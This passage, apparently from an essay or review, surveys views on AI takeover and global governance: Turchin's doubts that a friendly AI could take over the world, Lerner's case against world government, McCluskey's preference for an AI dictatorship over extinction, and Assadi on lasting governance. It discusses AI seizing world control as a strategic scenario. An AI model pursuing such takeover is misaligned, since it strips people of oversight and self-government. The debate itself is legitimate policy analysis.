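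Turchin is much less confident that a friendly AI could take over the world. It would have to be a military AI at some stage and work the first time, which he considers very unlikely. A world with several AIs offers more chances to learn, because if the first one is badly made but cannot defeat the others, people can study what went wrong before building the next.

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), law professor Craig Lerner calls the idea that global threats need global governance "little more than linguistic parallelism", since the threats are so different from one another. He argues that separate and even competing governments have advantages, including redundancy and clearer accountability to voters. He also thinks a global sovereign with modern technology and a mission to save humanity would be more dangerous than any nation state.

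Lerner's argument is convincing for asteroids, where one country's success protects everyone, and for policies that countries can copy from each other. It is less convincing where one careless country could kill people everywhere, because voters cannot hold anyone accountable after an extinction. His fear of a crusading world government applies in both cases, but it has to be weighed against the danger such a government would prevent.

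*Gaming the Future* calls for people to prevent a takeover of the world "at all costs". McCluskey disagrees, and would much rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead, since even Putin shares many goals with other people. McCluskey also doubts that a single AI with one goal would have to plan everything centrally, as the Soviet Union did. Some companies aim almost entirely at profit and still let their employees try different ways of making it. Such an AI could therefore allow a lot of experimentation, though it could also end that experimentation at any time.

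A world government would also have to last. Assadi points out that if it broke up after a million years, it would have covered only a small part of the time life on Earth can continue, and the competition would start again. An agreement between states could break up in the same way. Of Assadi's three conditions, only a strong defence would let communities go their own way without anyone's permission. But if the defence arrived after one actor had taken control, it would protect that actor from everybody else.
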